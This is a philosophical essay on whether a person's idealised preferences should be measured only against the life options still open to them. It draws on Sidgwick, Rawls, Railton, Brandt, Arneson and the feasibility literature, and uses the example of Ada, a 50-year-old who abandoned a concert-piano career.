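# Should a Person's Idealised Preferences Be Judged Only Against the Options Still Open to Them?

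## Judging a person's good by what they would want if better informed

Welfare, also called well-being or a person's good, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. It does not include a life's other merits, such as its moral worth or its usefulness to others. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, follows a common division of theories of welfare into three kinds. On some theories, welfare consists in mental states such as pleasure. On others, it consists in goods such as health, education and friendship, which benefit people whatever they feel or want. On preference theories, which became influential among economists and philosophers in the twentieth century, a life goes well to the extent that the person's own preferences are satisfied.

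Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest version of the desire theory. Getting what one wants is good for one in itself, not getting it is bad, and the stronger the want, the more its fulfilment counts. A want is fulfilled when the wanted thing comes about, even if the person never learns of it. One can judge a whole life either by adding up all the fulfilled and frustrated wants in it or by asking which whole life the person most wants to lead. The results can differ, because a person may prefer a life in which fewer wants are fulfilled. Talk of an ideal life belongs with the second method.

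Many defenders of preference theories judge a person's good by what the person would want, or what life the person would plan, with better information and reasoning, rather than by what the person happens to want. These theorists then have to decide which lives the better-informed person is choosing among, including whether to count lives that are no longer possible. Some of the best versions of a person's life may already be out of reach when we assess it, through bad luck or the person's own decisions.

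### Why actual wants mislead

In an example from Heathwood, a man wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If getting what he wants is good for him, then eating the pie is good for him, and it plainly isn't. The usual fix is to count only the wants he would have if he knew the facts. If he knew about the allergy, he probably wouldn't want the pie.

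Knowing the facts may not be enough to correct a person's desires. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, which contains perhaps the first thorough discussion of the desire theory, mentions the pleasure of drinking champagne that is sure to disagree with the drinker. The drinker foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so knowing about them does not weaken the desire. Most later versions of the theory therefore require the person to grasp the facts vividly as well as accept them.

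Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out the repaired theory one condition at a time. The person needs full information about the thing wanted and about what would follow from getting it. Many writers also require information about the alternatives, since a want formed in ignorance of something better is poorly grounded, though Shemmer has doubts about this condition. The person must also be able to understand the information, have some experience of what the various lives would be like, and be instrumentally rational, which means fitting means to ends without mistakes. Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have with full information, vivid understanding and no errors of reasoning.

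Heathwood himself thinks we can explain the pie case without asking what the man would want if he were better informed. Eating the pie is good for the man in itself, since he very much wants it, but bad for him on the whole, because it will frustrate many of his other wants, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. An advantage of this reply is that nobody has to guess what the man would want in a condition he has never been in. It seems weaker when someone has never learned of a better life, because they may then have no frustrated want to weigh against the satisfied ones. Fumagalli reports that most philosophers and welfare economists think the objections to relying on actual preferences, taken together, cast serious doubt on doing so. Fumagalli also distinguishes informed preferences, which rest on accurate information and considered judgement but may still be incomplete or partly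 inconsistent, from ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. The formulas that follow mostly lean towards the second, stronger requirement.

### Ada

Suppose Ada is 50. She could have become a concert pianist, but she gave up her training at 20, and no amount of practice would make that career possible now. Suppose also that a fully informed Ada, comparing whole lives, would rank the concert pianist's life above every other life she could have had.

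The option set is the set of lives or courses of action from which a theory picks the ideal. Ada's ideal plan is the course of life that her idealised preferences rank highest within a given option set. If the set includes the concert career, her ideal plan is the pianist's life, but if it is restricted to what she can do from 50 on, her ideal plan is something else, perhaps a life with a lot of teaching, even though her preferences are exactly the same. Philosophers' descriptions of full information and good reasoning don't settle which option set to use. To find out which one they choose, one has to look at the small clauses in their formulas.

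### Lines of conduct open to the agent

Sidgwick's chapter on the word "good" contains two definitions, and they treat unreachable things in opposite ways.

Sidgwick's simpler definition starts from the observation that a prudent man tries to stop wanting what he cannot get by his own action, such as fine weather, perfect health, and great wealth or fame. With practice these wants weaken, but he does not judge the things any less good. The strength of an actual want therefore cannot be the measure of goodness. Sidgwick instead uses how strongly the person would want the thing "if it were judged attainable by voluntary action", supposing also that he had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what having it would be like. Whether he can actually get the thing then does not affect how good it is for him. Perfect health is good for a man with an incurable illness because he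 would want it if he thought he could get it. Ada's concert career is good for her at 50 for the same reason.

This settles only which particular things are good. Champagne may taste exactly as expected and still be a bad choice because of the hangover. To define a person's "good on the whole", Sidgwick therefore considers only desires that result in choice, setting aside things a person may regard as desirable but imprudent to aim at. He first proposes that a man's good on the whole is what he would seek if he could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of seeking it. He then objects that some kinds of conduct change what people want, so that they come to prefer a lesser good to a greater one and never regret it. Sidgwick writes that we think it all the worse for a man if he lives out his days as a contented pig "when he might have been something better".

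The amended formula fixes the problem by having the man compare courses of action before he takes any of them. His future good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, the consequences of "all the different lines of conduct open to him". The words "future", "now" and "open to him" all limit the options to what he can do from the present moment on. Ada's options therefore include the concert career when she is 20 but not when she is 50.

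The complaint about the contented pig compares the life the man has with one he might have had. Suppose he has sunk so far that nothing could rouse him. The better life is then no longer among the lines of conduct open to him, so the amended formula, if someone applies it at that point, leaves out the loss that prompted the amendment. It would include that loss if someone applied it just before his decline. Sidgwick seems to have the moment of choice in mind throughout, which would explain why he doesn't discuss the difference timing makes.

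Sidgwick does not quite settle on this formula. He calls it an "intelligible and admissible interpretation" of good on the whole but thinks it closer to common sense to include a dictate of reason. On this preferred reading, my ultimate good on the whole is what I should practically desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. The word "practically" still links good to action. A page later, though, Sidgwick weakens that link for good conduct. He says that a right action must be in a person's power in a strict sense but a good one need not be, and that there are many excellences of behaviour that no effort of will can produce, at least directly and at the moment. The chapter therefore offers support both for excluding closed options and for including them.

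### Reasonably favourable circumstances

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) needs an account of people's good to say which things, such as liberty and income, everyone has reason to want, whatever else they want. He models this account on Sidgwick's formula, which he applies to plans of life.

For Rawls, a rational plan has to pass two tests. First, it must be consistent with certain principles of rational choice, given all the relevant features of the person's situation. These principles include using the most effective means to one's ends, preferring the plan more likely to succeed, and preferring the more inclusive plan, so that someone who can do in Paris everything they want to do in Rome, and more, should go to Paris. Rawls does not expect these principles to single out one plan. They leave a group of plans that are better than all the others but not better than each other. Second,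 the plan must be the one in this group that the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", which requires full awareness of the relevant facts and careful thought about what carrying out each plan would be like. Rawls assumes that the person has the facts right, makes no errors of calculation, and is not mistaken about what they really want. The plan chosen this way determines the person's real good. Someone who reasons well from incomplete information may choose a different plan, which is only subjectively rational.

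So far, Rawls's option set looks like Sidgwick's. He repeats the phrase about courses of conduct "open to him" when he paraphrases Sidgwick, and elsewhere he speaks of the best plan open to a person. But when he states the theory briefly, early in the book and again when he returns to the topic, he says that a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life "given reasonably favorable circumstances".

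Many people do not live in reasonably favourable circumstances. If we take the clause literally, we must consider the plan such a person would follow in better conditions than their own, so the options include lives that may never have been open to them. Ada's case does not require such a wide set of options, since her concert career was once a real possibility.

The surrounding text counts against the literal reading. A few sentences after the short statement, Rawls describes a rational plan as one the person draws up "subject to the conditions that confront him", and he calls a plan rational when no available alternative would be preferable. Later, in his account of happiness, he says that a person is happy, roughly, when a rational plan drawn up under more or less favourable conditions is going well and he is confident that it will continue to. Rawls explains that he needs the qualification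 about conditions because, where nature is harsh and other people are oppressive, even a rational plan may amount to accepting the lesser evil. On this explanation, favourable circumstances distinguish being happy from making the best of things, and they add no options. This is probably the better reading of the book as a whole, but the difficulty remains because the short statement is about a person's good, and Rawls doesn't mention happiness until the next sentence.

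Rawls's remarks on regret illustrate the two measures. He says that a person who had accurate information and followed the best plan open to him has no reason to regret his choice, even if the plan "is not a good one judged absolutely". The person may still regret having to live in circumstances that made a happy life impossible, and may even wish he had never been born. Rawls thus judges the choice against the options that were open, and the resulting life against "some ideal standard". He does not say what goes into that standard, or whether falling short of it is a loss of welfare or just a sad fact about the world.

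It is also unclear when a person's ideal plan starts. Rawls wants people to see their lives as one whole, and he says that the importance they give to its different parts should not depend on what point in it they have reached. If Ada's ideal plan covers her whole life, it starts long before she was 50 and can include the concert career. But Rawls also says that at any given time rational persons decide between plans in view of their situation. If that applies here, the plan starts now and can't include the career. Both claims are in the same chapter, and Rawls had little need to choose between them because he was mostly interested in people who still have their plans ahead of them.

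### Wants that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt defines a rational desire as one that would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person brings the relevant facts vividly to mind and reflects on them without any appeal to values. Loeb (1995) describes it in Brandt's words as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information.

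Brandt's test doesn't restrict the options a person may consider. It limits the facts to those that are available, but not what the person may want in light of them. The test applies in the same way to desires for attainable and unattainable things. When Brandt uses it to guide a decision, the options come from the decision. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a post in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. The professor compares two jobs because he has received an offer, not because the definition of a rational desire limits him to those options.

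One of the facts Ada must hold vividly in mind is that she can't have the concert career. Her wish for it may survive, since people do go on wanting things they know to be impossible, and then the career remains among the things she rationally desires. Or the wish may fade, like the wishes of Sidgwick's prudent man, and then the career is no longer among them. Whether a closed option counts therefore depends on how the particular person reacts to knowing it is closed. Two women with the same talent and history could get different results just because one of them lets go of things more easily.

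This would be easier to accept if the fading of a wish showed that its object had stopped being good. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* casts doubt on that. It argues that Brandt confuses reasoning with a process in which repeated exposure reshapes a person's associations, and that his test therefore separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational from irrational. If that is right, Ada has adjusted well if she has stopped wishing for the stage, but it is still an open question whether the lost career belongs in the standard for judging her life.

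### The present situation

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what the informed person would want for his actual, uninformed self, rather than what he would want for himself as an informed person. Heathwood explains why with an example from the philosopher James Griffin. Suppose that Griffin would love caviar if he had full experience of it. Giving him caviar now, before he has acquired the taste, still may not benefit him.

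The remedy is the ideal advisor, an imagined, fully informed version of the person. What this advisor would wish for the actual person determines what is good for that person. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's work on these theories, puts the idea as a question: what would my fully informed self have me pursue? Railton names the actual person A and the informed version A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's constitution, capacities, circumstances and history. We ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself "in the actual condition and circumstances of A", not what A+ wants for himself. Critics have doubted whether such an advisor is possible and whether he would wish A well, but the formula's treatment of options is fairly clear regardless of those doubts.

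Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and would want Lonnie to want the clear fluid. Railton says the facts that make this advice correct include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of continued dehydration, and "the effects and availability of various sorts of liquids". Availability is therefore one of many facts that the advisor takes into account in Railton's theory.

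Railton words the idea a little differently in a companion paper, "Facts and Values". In the passage Shemmer quotes, a person's good is whatever he would wish to find himself wanting or pursuing if he considered "his present situation" with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. A footnote in *Moral Realism* adds that something is good for A at a time only if the facts that give A an interest in it exist at that time. Railton says there that the way interests change over time raises issues he can't go into.

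The difference from Rawls's short statement is clear in the case of a farmer in a famine. If "reasonably favorable circumstances" is read literally, the farmer's good depends on the plan he would follow if the harvests were decent, even if nobody in his country is in such circumstances. Railton's advisor has to imagine being in the famine, as the farmer actually is, and ask what to want there.

Ada's advisor is considering a woman of 50 who gave up training thirty years ago. He knows her history and may think a concert career would have been the best life she could have had, but he would hardly want her to pursue it now. Even so, Railton's clause doesn't quite amount to a rule that only open options count. It fixes the situation the advisor considers, but he can want Ada to want anything in that situation. He might want her to keep some of the old longing, say because it keeps her playing.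 Closed options will usually drop out because a sensible advisor sees no point in a person's wanting them. That is a judgement about whether the want is useful, and it doesn't establish that the closed life itself has no place in the standard for judging her good.

### Two answers

Later writers often put the limit on options into the clause about information. One version in Shemmer's sequence requires that a person have full information about, and experience of, all the possible lives "that are available to me". Fumagalli likewise speaks of accurate information about the available options. Norlin's summary is looser and has the person understand the various ways she might live her life. None of this wording quite settles Ada's case. "Available" may mean available now or available at some point in her life. And a limit on what a person has to know differs from a limit on what her ideal may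 include. Ada might need to know what a concert career is like in order to choose well among the lives she has left, even if her ideal can't include that career.

There are two ways to settle the question outright. The restrictive answer is that only open options belong in the option set. An option is open if it is a course of life the person can still follow from the time at which we judge her welfare. We then compare Ada's life at 50 with the best life she can lead from 50 on. Her fully informed preference for the pianist's life may be genuine, but it does not help determine her ideal plan, any more than a preference for being able to fly would.

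The other answer also counts closed options, which are courses of life that were once possible for the person but no longer are. Ada's ideal plan is then the pianist's life, which she can no longer lead, and her actual life falls short of it by however much better that life would have been. Someone who gives this answer can agree that it would be foolish to advise her to pursue that life now.

Both answers accept that a person's good depends on idealised preferences, and both can use the same account of full information and sound reasoning. They also agree that when Ada was 20 and the concert career was open to her, her ideal plan was the pianist's life. They start to disagree on the day the career closes, even though what Ada wants, or would want if she knew everything, need not change that day.

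## What it means for an option to be still open

On the restrictive answer, Ada's ideal plan at 50 must be a course of life she can still follow. How many lives that leaves her depends on what "can" means. People sometimes use the word for anything that involves no contradiction, and sometimes only for what a person could bring herself to do. Several increasingly strict tests lie between these extremes, and each gives Ada a different set of options.

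### Five readings of "can"

The loosest test is logical possibility, which a life passes if its description contains no contradiction. Ada can't spend her thirties touring the world and also never leave her home town in that decade. Almost anything else passes, even a life in which she gives a recital in Vienna and another in New York ten minutes later. That life fails the test of physical possibility, which requires consistency with the laws of nature.

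Even when Ada is 50, the pianist's life is logically and physically possible. Training through her twenties and making her debut at 26 would involve no contradiction and break no law of nature. If "open" meant possible in either of these senses, the career would still be open to her, and the restrictive answer would exclude none of the options in dispute. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, rejects these senses of "possible" for a similar reason. It is logically and physically possible for him to eradicate poverty single-handedly, but it isn't feasible.

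A stricter test passes a life only if it is consistent with everything that has happened up to the time of evaluation. Ada stopped training at 20, so this test rules out every life in which she carried on. It has to leave her future choices open, because if it fixed those as well as her past, the only life left would be the one she will actually lead.

A concert career that Ada begins at 50 still passes this test, because nothing in the past strictly rules out her hitting the right keys night after night by extraordinary luck. Similarly, Brennan and Southwood (2007) point out in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* that someone ignorant of medicine isn't able to perform a successful brain operation, even though his doing so is neither logically nor physically impossible. The next test is therefore whether the option is within the person's abilities. Ada's late career fails it, since no amount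 of practice would make her good enough.

This test must cover abilities that a person can acquire. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of someone who can't speak Portuguese but can enrol in a class, and so is able to speak it later. Likewise, if Ada lacks the qualification she needs to teach piano but could earn it in a two-year course, teaching is open to her. The philosopher Holly Goldman gives a more exact definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A person is able now to do something later if there is a sequence of acts leading to it, she is able to do the first one now, and doing each act would leave her able to do the next. Da Cunha Cavalcanti Silva (2024), in *The Philosophy of Feasibility*, holds that feasibility consists only in which agents exist and what abilities they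 have.

It matters that the options are whole courses of life. Hamlin (2017) points out in *Feasibility Four Ways* that actions may each be feasible but not feasible together. Ada could take the teaching course or spend the next two years abroad with her daughter, but she can't do both. If we checked her prospects one at a time, we might put together an ideal that she could never live.

On the strictest test, an option is open only if the person could bring herself to take it. Suppose Ada would still play well if she walked on stage to accompany singers at local concerts, but her stage fright is so bad that she can't make herself walk on. Accompanying singers then fails this test. Brennan and Southwood, however, define the feasible as what a person would have a reasonable chance of achieving if they tried. Their example is a father who is too lazy to get up for his daughter's hockey game.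 He almost certainly won't go, but going is feasible for him because he would get there if he tried. By the same definition, accompanying singers is open to Ada.

Southwood later describes a problem for this definition, from joint work with the philosopher Pablo Gilabert. In their imagined case, the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't try to save someone drowning among some harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the definition, but many people think it isn't.

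Lawford-Smith ignores a person's own motivation when judging what is feasible for them, mainly so that people can't escape a demand by being unwilling to meet it. But Lawford-Smith grants that in extreme cases a phobia or an addiction can make someone unable to act. The reason for ignoring motivation concerns duties, and Ada has no duty to accompany singers. We can ask how well her life could still go without deciding whether to excuse her, so there is less reason to disregard her stage fright. Laziness seems different. It would be odd to say that a better life is closed to the father because he prefers to stay in bed. When judging welfare, then, we should probably draw the line between not wanting to try and not being able to, though it will often be hard to tell which applies.

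### The lives left at 50

*Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (Arneson, 1989) describes a person's prospects as a decision tree. Someone entering adulthood faces several choices. Each choice has possible outcomes, each outcome brings new choices, and so on. Any path from the first choice to the end of the tree is a complete possible life.

Suppose Ada's options form a small tree that forks in two every ten years. At 20 she can keep training or give up. If she gives up, at 30 she can move to the capital or stay in her home town, at 40 start a business or remain an employee, at 50 qualify as a piano teacher or keep her present job, and at 60 retire or go on working. If she keeps training, she meets different forks but the same number of them. With five forks, the tree at 20 contains 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 complete lives. She keeps training in 16 of them, and the pianist's life is one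 of those 16.

When she gives up, those 16 lives are no longer open. Her choices at 30 and 40 cut the remaining 16 to eight and then to four. The four lives still open at 50 share the same thirty years from 20 to 50, and differ only in whether she teaches and when she retires. The lives open at 50 are therefore the ones open at 20 that match what has actually happened since.

The set of open options only shrinks, even though people learn new skills. Ada can manage an office at 50, which she could not do at 20. But a life in which she learned to manage one was already on the tree at 20, so her new skill adds no new path.

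The set of open options is sure to shrink only if we define it by what is possible given the past. If we define it by what is within Ada's abilities, it can also gain options. Suppose a tremor in her hands has kept her from teaching, and when she is 45 surgeons develop an operation that cures it. At 20, she could not have secured that cure by any sequence of acts. Hamlin makes a similar point about space flight, which was infeasible given what people knew in the early twentieth century, although the laws of physics always allowed it. Other people's discoveries, or luck, can thus make a life possible that Ada could not have made possible herself, though not a life in which she spent her twenties differently.

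### What closes an option

A person can close an option by her own choice, but other people, accidents and ageing can close options too. Two other women were as talented as Ada at 20, but one lost her place when a new government barred women from the conservatories, and the other crushed her hand in a car door. If the three women's circumstances are otherwise the same at 50, they have the same options open to them. None of the five tests depends on how an option was closed.

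An option closes when the last chance to take a necessary step has gone. Ageing rarely closes an option by itself. Ada chose to stop training at 20, but she could presumably have gone back at 21, and getting older made her choice final. Her career may therefore have closed some years after her decision. An option can also close well before the time when the person would have taken it. Brennan and Southwood discuss Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six but at five goes to a film at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. By five it is already too late for him to keep the promise.

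Adams knew what he was doing, but Brennan and Southwood also mention a traveller who carelessly misses the only plane that would have got him to a friend's wedding. Arneson treats choice and carelessness alike when the question is fairness between people. Suppose Smith and Jones have equal opportunities on Monday, and on Tuesday Smith chooses badly or behaves negligently and ends up with worse opportunities. Arneson says they still have equal opportunity in an extended sense, because Smith is responsible for the difference. This is a judgement about what Smith can fairly complain of, and it doesn't make the lost opportunities available again.

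When other people make an option unavailable, it matters when they do so. If the conservatories had never admitted women, the concert career would never have been open to the woman they excluded, so it couldn't have closed. Someone who counts closed options as well as open ones would then give her a lower ideal than if the ban had come when she was 21. Some readers will find that hard to accept, since the earlier ban seems to have harmed her more. Reading "once possible" more loosely could avoid this result, but if logical possibility were enough, every life that anyone could coherently describe would once have been possible for her. So those who count closed options need a test of possibility as much as those who exclude them. In Ada's case the ability test gives the expected result, because at 20 she could have become a concert pianist through a series of steps.

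### Could, but wouldn't

Suppose the best of Ada's four remaining lives is one in which she teaches. She is able to finish the course, and no phobia would stop her. But if she enrolled, she would get bored and drop out in the first winter, having given up her job and lost the fees. It is unclear whether the teaching life is open to her.

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about cases like this. PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics* describes their common structure. A person can do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well would be best and doing it badly worst, but if she did it, she would do it badly.

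The standard case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper that the student is about to present as a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review but, after agreeing, would freely fail to do so.

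Actualists think the professor should decline. In their view, whether an act is right depends on what would actually happen if the person did it, and declining would turn out better for the student than agreeing. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts the professor can perform. The two sides disagree about whether agreeing and then writing the review is one of the options that matter, though they can agree about what the professor is able to do.

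The main problem for possibilism is that if the professor follows its recommendation and agrees to write the review, the worst outcome follows. This would be so even if the student's life depended on the result. Possibilists reply that the professor's duty is to agree and write the review, and that the professor ought to decline only given that the review will not be written.

Christopher Woodard's version of the problem, which the encyclopedia also reports, concerns welfare more directly because only the person's own good is at stake. In it, Smith is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she wouldn't board and would waste the money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. Philosophers' intuitions about such cases are mixed, but Woodard seems right about the ticket.

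Actualism has the opposite problem of letting people off too lightly. The professor escapes a duty to the student simply by being the kind of person who would neglect it. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

If we chose option sets by what people would actually do, something similar would happen to judgements of welfare. Suppose Ada has a sister with the same abilities and the same four lives ahead of her, but Ada gives up more easily. For that reason alone, Ada would have the less demanding ideal: hers would be to keep her present job, while her sister's would be to teach. If both sisters had Ada's present job, Ada could be living up to her ideal while her sister fell short of hers.

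Jackson and Pargetter's own view suggests a way out. They separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare, in a passage of their paper quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). They are actualists about evaluation, but they think the right set of options depends on the question. To find out whether someone ought to do a particular act, we compare it with what they would do instead. To find out what they ought to do over a period, we compare all the fully specified courses of action possible in that period. On this view the professor ought to agree and write the review, yet ought not to agree. These answers don't contradict each other, because they come from different sets of options, and if the professor did agree and write the review, there would be no duty to decline.

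An ideal plan covers the rest of a person's life, so the question about a period is the one that applies to it. A life in which Ada enrols, finishes the course and teaches includes her not dropping out, so her tendency to drop out can't lower the value of that life, though it is a good reason for her not to enrol. Someone can therefore be an actualist about whether Ada should enrol and still count the teaching life among her open options.

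Douglas Portmore takes a middle position. *What Are Our Options?* defines a person's options at a given time as the acts that are then "scrupulously securable" by her. Roughly, an act is securable in this sense if intentions she could form at that time, together with attitudes it would be reasonable for her to have, would lead her to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doug can make sure of eating a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it, so the healthy dinner is not scrupulously securable for him.

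On this view, the teaching life is open to Ada if some resolution she could make today, perhaps to enrol with a friend, would keep her on the course through the winter. If she would drop out whatever she resolved now, that life isn't open, and she has to treat next winter's boredom as she would treat someone else's behaviour. Critics object that this view too lets people escape duties through their own bad character. The test also seems too strict. If a woman can't yet commit herself to finishing a course but will be able to finish it when the time comes, that life is still open to her.

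### Tastes that resist correction

Ada might also be unable to enjoy the life her fully informed self would choose. Arneson, who identifies welfare with the satisfaction of idealised preferences, deals with this problem by working out those preferences in two stages.

A person's first-best preferences are those she would have after ideal deliberation, assuming the results could correct her actual preferences at no cost. Her second-best preferences are those she would have after deliberating again, this time considering how strongly she actually resists advice about what to want, what it would cost to educate her out of that resistance, and how likely such education is in her lifetime. Arneson imagines that he has a settled taste for cheap thrills that would not survive ideal deliberation. Someone choosing him a birthday present purely for the sake of his welfare should probably buy a bottle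 of jug wine rather than a volume of Shelley. The poetry would satisfy his first-best preference, but he isn't going to come to enjoy it.

Suppose a fully informed Ada would rank playing chamber music with other amateurs above every other way of spending her evenings. The real Ada has grown impatient with practice and prefers television. At the first stage we ignore her impatience, and at the second we count what it would take to overcome it. Chamber music may still rank first if six months of lessons would bring back her old pleasure in it, but probably not if that would take ten miserable years. Arneson thus treats resistance to change mostly as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of changing, whereas the ability tests give a yes or no answer.

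The likelihood that the education will happen is a separate consideration, and counting it reintroduces actualism. Ada might never take six months of lessons, even if they were cheap and certain to work. If that removes chamber music from her second-best preferences, her ideal is lowered because of what she will do, even though she could easily do otherwise. This makes sense for someone buying her a present, who has to take her as she is, but it is less convincing as an account of the best life still open to her.

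In a 1995 postscript, Arneson adds that people differ in their ability to make prudent choices and stick to them. He suggests that we ask how well a person's life could be expected to go if she were as prudent as one could reasonably expect, given those abilities. This is easier on Ada than the ability test, but harder on her than a forecast of what she will do. We would allow for her finding it unusually hard to stick to a plan, but not for her simply not bothering. Arneson admits that it is hard to tell natural willpower from the results of a person's own efforts to improve her character, so it may be unclear how much prudence to expect of anyone.

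### A 2% chance

The discussion so far has treated options as either open or closed, but people also call some things more feasible than others. In Southwood's example, it is more feasible for Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum-seekers this year than this week. Possibility doesn't seem to have degrees in this way.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith therefore propose two tests in *Political Feasibility*, one categorical and one comparative. As Hamlin sets them out, something passes the categorical test only if no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, rules it out. On the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if an agent who tried to bring it about would be more likely to succeed, given soft constraints, which for Lawford-Smith include economic, institutional and cultural facts. A music college's reluctance to admit a student of 50 would make Ada's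 plans less feasible, but her own reluctance to apply would not, because the comparison assumes that she tries.

Lawford-Smith also states the two ideas as probabilities. P(O | A) is the probability of an outcome O if someone performs the action A. O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if P(O | A) is greater than zero for at least one available action. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A) for the available action that makes O most likely. To judge how feasible it is to break a window, we consider throwing a brick at it, not staring at it.

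Now suppose that at age 50 Ada could also give up everything else to write music, with a 2% chance of becoming a successful composer. Suppose too that the composer's life would be worth roughly 100 to her, trying and failing roughly 50, and teaching, which she could be sure of, roughly 70.

If any chance above zero makes a life open, Ada's ideal plan is the composer's life, which scores 100. But then very unlikely lives count too, including one in which she wins ten lotteries in a day, and nearly everyone's ideal will be a fantasy like that. The natural remedy is a cut-off. Brennan and Southwood's requirement of a "reasonable" chance works like one, though they give no figure. With a cut-off of 5%, the composer's life is closed and Ada's ideal plan is to teach, which scores 70.

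A cut-off treats a 2% chance as no chance and a 6% chance as a certainty. It also produces sudden jumps. If Ada's chance had slipped from 5.1% last year to 4.9% this year, the value of her ideal would have fallen from 100 to 70, although her prospects had barely changed.

We could instead weight each result by its probability. Trying to compose is then worth 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 50 = 51, below the 70 she would get from teaching. Her chance of success would have to be above 40% for composing to have the higher expected value. Lawford-Smith favours this general approach, which weighs feasibility together with the desirability of the outcome and the risks of the attempt. It works well for deciding what to attempt. But an ideal plan is supposed to be a life, and 51 isn't the value of any life Ada could lead, since trying to compose would leave her with either 100 or 50. To describe the best life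 still open to her, it is more informative to list each candidate with its chance: teaching at 70, which she can count on, and composing at 100, with a 2% chance.

Ada's chance of a career as a concert pianist must have faded in the same way. It was good at 20, smaller at 25 and perhaps one in a thousand at 35, before it reached zero. Unless we count the option as open until the chance is zero, the day it closed depends on where we put the cut-off.

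## Ranking lives, measuring shortfall and giving advice

Someone judging Ada's life at 50 may want to know how good it is, how far it falls below the best life, or what she should do next. Idealised preferences can help answer these questions by ranking lives, by identifying the best life in the option set as a benchmark for her actual life, and by guiding action. It might be right to include closed options for one of these purposes but not for another.

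Let U(life) be the value of a whole life according to Ada's idealised preferences, with higher numbers for the lives they rank higher. Let F be the set of lives still open at the time of evaluation. Then:

- level = U(life)
- shortfall = the maximum of U over the option set − U(life)
- advice = the life in F with the highest U

We can set aside Ada's slim chance of becoming a composer and the figures that went with it, and assume her lives have the values below. Each value covers a whole life, including past years.

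| Life | U | Open at 50? | Shortfall from the best of all the lives | Shortfall from the best open life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert pianist | 100 | No | 0 | – |
| Piano teacher | 75 | Yes | 25 | 0 |
| Amateur player | 70 | Yes | 30 | 5 |
| Carrying on as now | 60 | Yes | 40 | 15 |
| Practising eight hours a day, with no career | 30 | Yes | 70 | 45 |

If Ada carries on as now, her level is 60. On the restrictive answer, the option set is F, so the benchmark is teaching and her shortfall is 75 − 60 = 15. If closed options count too, the benchmark is the concert career and her shortfall is 100 − 60 = 40. Her level is 80% of the benchmark in the first case and 60% in the second, though the level itself hasn't changed. The advice is also the same. Ada should teach, because teaching has the highest U of anything she can still do.

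The two shortfalls differ by 25 points, the gap between the concert career and teaching. So Ada can no longer do anything about 25 of the 40 points, but she can still make up the other 15.

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, reads Rawls as measuring a person's welfare by how their actual life compares with their ideal one. Raibley objects that a person's second-best life may look nothing like their best one, so resemblance to the ideal is a poor measure of welfare. For example, of the lives open to Ada, the one with eight hours of daily practice looks most like a concert pianist's, but it ranks last. The shortfall formula avoids this problem because it compares the values of lives rather than their details.

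### Ranking without a best life

We can rank two lives without a benchmark. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues for the corresponding claim about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2008). He points out that we can judge a Picasso better than a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture. We also don't need to describe a perfectly just society to see that a country would be more just if everyone had medical insurance. Similarly, we can tell that playing as an amateur would be better for Ada than carrying on as now without settling which life would be best of all.

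Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects the claim that descriptions of the ideal are redundant in this way, though it agrees with Sen that theorists should spend more of their effort on possible improvements. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, grants that comparisons are all we need to choose between available options, but argues that convictions about what full justice requires may help us make those comparisons.

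Something similar could happen with welfare. By thinking about the concert career, Ada might discover that what she really loves is playing for other people, which may help her rank the lives still open to her. The closed life would then be useful as evidence, even for someone who refuses to use it as a benchmark.

Under the restrictive answer, Ada's preference for the concert career may still be genuine, so U can assign that career a value even if we don't use it as the benchmark.

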